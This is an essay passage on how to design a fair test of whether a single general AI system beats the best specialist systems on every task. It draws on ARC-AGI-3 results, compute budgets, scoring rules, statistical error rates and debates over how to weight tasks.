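Developers must hand over the generalist before the test tasks are drawn, or they could train it for exactly those tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games, keeps some of them hidden so that no system can memorise them.

The specialists' builders need to know the task to specialise, so after the draw they get a description and practice examples, but not the test questions. The generalist gets the same material and may learn from it. When it has learned every task, a single copy should attempt them all again in random order. Without this check, a system that forgot chess while learning chemistry could pass by becoming a new specialist for each task.

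Builders of specialists should use only methods that existed when the generalist was frozen. OpenAI's o3 had the advantage of being newer when it beat the specialist o1-ioi. A specialist built a year after the freeze could likewise win because it is newer. But builders should be free to start from a copy of the frozen generalist, since a specialist made that way may well be the strongest rival.

### Equal budgets and a reason to win

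*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had to run without internet access, with four graphics chips and 12 hours for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and one chip and nine hours for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder started with a general language model of 176 billion parameters and, to make it fit, removed some of its expert groups and stored the others at three bits per number. It scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards. A system that wins under such limits may owe some of its success to good compression, and might lose to another system on bigger machines. Organisers should therefore repeat the test under several different limits on computing power and time.

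A test should set one budget for the whole task rather than a budget for each step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the foundation's own software, the model scored 62.7 per cent at its maximum reasoning effort and 38.6 per cent at medium effort. The maximum setting also cost less, $26,098 compared with $48,090, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one.

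Training costs are harder to equalise, because nobody will spend as much on a specialist for one task as a company spends on a leading general model. One solution is to give every builder a free copy of the generalist and give both sides the same additional budget for learning the task. Builders could still train a model from scratch. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, a model trained this way, with only 76 million parameters, scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

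If builders gain nothing by beating the generalist, its lack of losses will be weak evidence that it is best. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's contest drew 8,466 teams and awarded nearly $1 million. The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25 per cent, up from 24 per cent a year earlier, at $0.20 per task for the earlier score (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Better general models must have contributed to that rise, but so did thousands of people trying to win. A $500,000 prize for each of 300 tasks would cost $150 million, so it would make sense to start with twenty tasks and continue only if no one beats the generalist on them.

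### Tools and composites

The software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra got its lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It got its near-perfect score, at lower cost, with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on an earlier model. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

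Faisal reports December results that show how this affects rankings. With the standard software, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8. With software suited to each company's model, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5.

The organisers should freeze and test the whole system, including its software and tools. They could run the test twice. In the open version, every entrant may call any public program, including Stockfish. Where the best specialist is already public, the generalist can easily tie with it by calling it, so the test there mainly measures how well it chooses programs. In the closed version, the generalist may use only programs it has written itself. A much lower score in the closed version would show that it depends on specialists made by other people.

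### Deciding what counts as a loss

The organisers also have to fix the scoring rules in advance. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Even if a revision is an improvement, anyone who does worse under it has grounds to object if it comes after the results. Before testing begins, the organisers should publish the scoring method, the time limit, the number of attempts and the margin that counts as a loss.

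They also have to allow for luck. Suppose the generalist truly ties with the best specialist on all 300 tasks, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false loss. The test would produce about 15 false losses. To keep the chance of even one below 5 per cent, the chance in each comparison has to be no more than one in 6,000.

Such a strict limit makes small differences hard to detect. If a specialist gets 96 per cent of questions right and the generalist gets 95, each system would need to answer about 17,000 questions on that task to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because neither can get an easier set by chance. When many specialists enter, the best score among them will be partly luck, so the leading specialist and the generalist should be tested again on new questions.

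### An example with five tasks

The following invented scores show how much depends on the choice of tasks and of measure.

| Task | Generalist | Best specialist | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 88 | 0 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Average | 77 | 83.2 | 7 |

The generalist wins two of the five tasks and ties one, so counting wins and ties makes its results look favorable. Its mean shortfall is 7 points when wins count as zero. The difference between the averages is smaller, at 6.2 points, because it includes the margins of the generalist's two wins.

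Without the fifth task, the generalist nearly ties the specialists, averaging 81.25 to their 81.5. Without the fourth and fifth, it leads by 85 to about 83.7 and loses on none of the remaining tasks. The organisers' choice of tasks can therefore make the same system look clearly worse than the specialists or slightly better.

The specialists' average also combines five different systems, so it is the score of a selector that always picks the right specialist for each task. If each specialist scored 10 on the four tasks it wasn't built for, the best of them would average 26, and the generalist would easily have the highest average of any single system.

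### One loss and 300 wins

A single fair loss refutes the claim that a system is best on every problem. In the example, the fourth task refutes it even if nobody accepts the fifth. Such a loss doesn't show that the system lacks general intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at things people find obvious, and that people also have blind spots, such as optical illusions.

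No number of wins can prove the claim, however, unless the test covers every task. Suppose that the generalist would lose on a share p of the tasks on the list. The chance that 300 random draws include no losses is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. So if the generalist gets through 300 tasks without losing, the organisers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would lose on fewer than about 1 per cent of such tasks. On a list of a million tasks, that still allows nearly 10,000 losses. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tasks.

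Random draws are also a slow way to find rare weaknesses. If the generalist would lose on one task in 1,000, a test with 300 tasks has only a 26 per cent chance of including such a loss. Researchers found KataGo's weakness at Go by training programs to look for it. Sceptics should therefore be able to nominate extra tasks. Testers would use the random sample to estimate how common losses are and the nominated tasks to check whether there are any at all. The rules would have to exclude tasks that consist of a single memorised answer.

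### Can anyone weigh the tasks fairly?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more fundamentally to any overall score. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that nobody can sort the many kinds of goals and environments into types, or weigh those types against one another, without making arbitrary choices. For example, they doubt that recognising shapes in a cluttered room belongs with solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of what minds do, but including it requires someone to decide how much it counts.

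How problems are divided into tasks can matter as much as how the tasks are weighted. Suppose the fifth task in the example is chess, and someone splits it into openings, middle games and endings, with each side keeping its chess score on all three. With seven tasks, the generalist averages 72.1 and the specialists average 85.1. The gap has doubled, although neither side's performance has changed.

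Testing whether one system is best on every problem doesn't require weights, because a system that never loses has at least as high an average as its rivals under any weights. But the result can depend on how people divide the tasks. If a generalist is 3 points better than a rival at openings and 2 points worse at endings, it wins when the two count as one task but loses on endings when they are separate.

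People who disagree about weights may also agree about the result. In the example, the generalist has the higher average only if

2w₁ + 2w₃ > 5w₄ + 30w₅,

where w₁ is the weight of the first task, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. That is impossible if the fifth task has more than one-sixteenth of the weight. Anyone who gives it more than that should conclude that the specialists are better on average, however they weigh the others.

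The weights can also come from a practical purpose. A hospital choosing software knows which tasks it needs done and roughly how often. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their goal for AI to tasks that have "utility". They don't define the word, but mention economic value and social agreement as options. Weights based on a purpose aren't neutral, but they make it possible to test a definite question, such as which software is best for that hospital's tasks.

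The objection is weaker when abilities rise and fall together. If scores on all tasks were perfectly correlated, every set of weights would rank systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite weak correlations among the skills of people and animals, but scores on different tasks are strongly correlated across large samples of AI models. The choice of weights therefore matters less in those samples than among today's leading models.

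### Tests that already exist

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Legg and Hutter's definition into a working test. Nobody can calculate the definition's sum over all computable environments, so they estimated it by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with a few symbols, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs count for more. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

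Legg and Veness tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its complex model of the world took longer to learn. The best agent therefore depended on how long the agents had to learn.

The test also depends on the language. Legg and Veness note that a language built around lists or logic would favour agents that are good at handling them. Small changes to their language made little difference, but they tried only one language. Many of the longer programs seemed incomprehensible to them, so it is hard to tell how closely a high score relates to success at real tasks. They suggest that a more complex language could imitate the real world and make each challenge as likely as it is in life, but would be far harder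 to develop.

ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026, is closer to ordinary problem-solving because a player must explore each game, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored below 1 per cent. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the maximum score. A test of the optimists' claim would need new tasks every time, because developers would soon build systems around the old ones.

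The games also compare AI with people rather than with the best specialist systems. ARC Prize includes only games that people can solve, and reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. A specialist can't beat a perfect score, so it could now win only by using fewer moves or less computing. The offline contest produced specialists of a sort, including Frieder's adapted language model, but they had much smaller budgets than the leading general models.

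Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. They argue that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so nobody could test them all. Measuring learning speed is a sensible way to test an AI that will meet unfamiliar problems, and it doesn't reward memorising a benchmark. But the organisers still have to choose which new tasks to use, so the problem of weights remains.

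They also have to say what level the system must reach and how to measure its learning speed. One system might learn from ten examples but need a day of computing, while another needs 1,000 examples and one minute. A system that learns quickly may also not end up best, as MC-AIXI's results show. Recording each system's score at several points during learning would be more informative. The generalist would be best on a task for every amount of data or computing only if no specialist was ahead of it at any of those points.

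### Problems beyond Earth

Every problem on Earth is also a problem in the universe, so one fair loss on Earth would refute the claim for both. Success on Earth can't confirm the claim for the universe, though, because nobody can draw a random sample of the problems that arise on distant planets.

Researchers could simulate other worlds and test systems on problems sampled from them, such as forecasting the weather on planets with different atmospheres. But the simulated problems would follow from the laws and conditions the researchers put in, so the results could be no more reliable than their physics. The claim about the whole universe therefore has to rest on the argument that physical laws give problems everywhere the same kinds of structure.

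### What each side should predict

The two sides can test their views without waiting for a perfect AI, because they should expect different trends as general models grow.

| Measurement | If one system can be best | If specialists keep winning somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled tasks with a fair loss | Falls towards zero | Levels off above zero |
| Generalist's errors divided by the best specialist's | Falls to 1 or below on every task | Stays above 1 on some tasks |
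| Extra memory needed to add a task without harming the others | Falls towards zero | Stays well above zero |
| Correlation between tasks among the leading models | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Gain from specialising a copy of the newest generalist | Disappears | Continues on some tasks |

The ratio of the two systems' error rates is a safer measure of the gap between them than the difference in their scores. Suppose a generalist gets 20 per cent of questions wrong and a specialist gets 10 per cent wrong, and a few years later the figures are 2 and 1 per cent. The difference has fallen from 10 percentage points to 1, which seems to show the generalist catching up, but the generalist still makes twice as many errors as the specialist.

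Over a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.78 in a group with low ability, but only 0.47 in a group with normal ability. If AI followed the same pattern, better models would have more varied strengths, as the sceptics expect. Hernández-Orallo looked for this pattern in a 2015 contest for programs that play video games, and in a set of very simple artificial worlds. The correlation didn't fall among the abler programs in either case, but the evidence that it rose was unclear. Correlations also tend to shrink when the systems in a group have similar scores, so later measurements will need to account for that.

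The gain from specialising is the easiest trend to follow, since a developer only needs to compare a model with a specialised copy of it. OpenAI published this gain for o1 but not for o3. If companies reported it for each new model on the same set of tasks, anyone could see whether it was approaching zero.
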